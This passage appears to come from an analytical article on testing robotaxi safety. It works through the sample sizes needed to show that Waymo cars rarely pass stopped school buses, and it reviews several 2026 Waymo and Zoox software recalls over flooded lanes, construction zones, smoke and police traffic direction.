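Suppose Waymo wanted to show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses. By the formula for tests without misses, the number of encounters n without a violation must satisfy

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

A single violation would raise the requirement to about 4,740 encounters. A fleet that meets thousands of school buses a week could perhaps reach either number within weeks, depending on how many of the buses have stopped with their signals on. Rarity is therefore much less of an obstacle here than for crashes.

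The harder part is making sure the encounters are valid evidence. Somebody has to confirm that each one was free of violations, using evidence that doesn't come from the classifier under test. The encounters should also involve the current software. The priority-vehicle fault appeared with one release, when Waymo's cars had already driven more than 100 million miles, so a clean record with earlier versions would have been falsely reassuring. And 2,995 encounters of all kinds provide little evidence about how the cars handle a bus seen from a side street if only a handful involved that view.

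Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March does not meet these conditions. It omits the number of encounters, the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend largely on where buses have cameras or police are watching. The target is also modest. At 3,000 stopped buses a week, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean three illegal passes every week.

### Other robotaxi recalls in 2026

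The later recalls also require distinguishing between failing to recognize a hazard and failing to respond to it properly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane that could be impassable and slow down without stopping. The detector worked in these cases, so its miss rate would not have revealed the problem.

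The construction-zone recall in July involved both kinds of error. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update for 3,871 vehicles addresses both problems and slows the car when it detects it may be in a construction zone. The Phoenix cases are the clearest examples in these recalls of cars failing to recognise a hazard, though Waymo does not say whether its training data lacked such signs.

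Another robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled its software in July because smoke could confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). Smoke can hide objects or be mistaken for one, so this could as easily be a sensor problem as a shortage of training examples.

On 20 November 2026, Waymo issued a further recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections where police or city workers direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* also describes a Waymo that tried to overtake a California police car that was weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. Here the car may detect the officer correctly but fail to interpret the instruction. Testing for that requires examples labelled with what the officer wanted drivers to do, because if the label is only "police officer", detecting the officer counts as a success.
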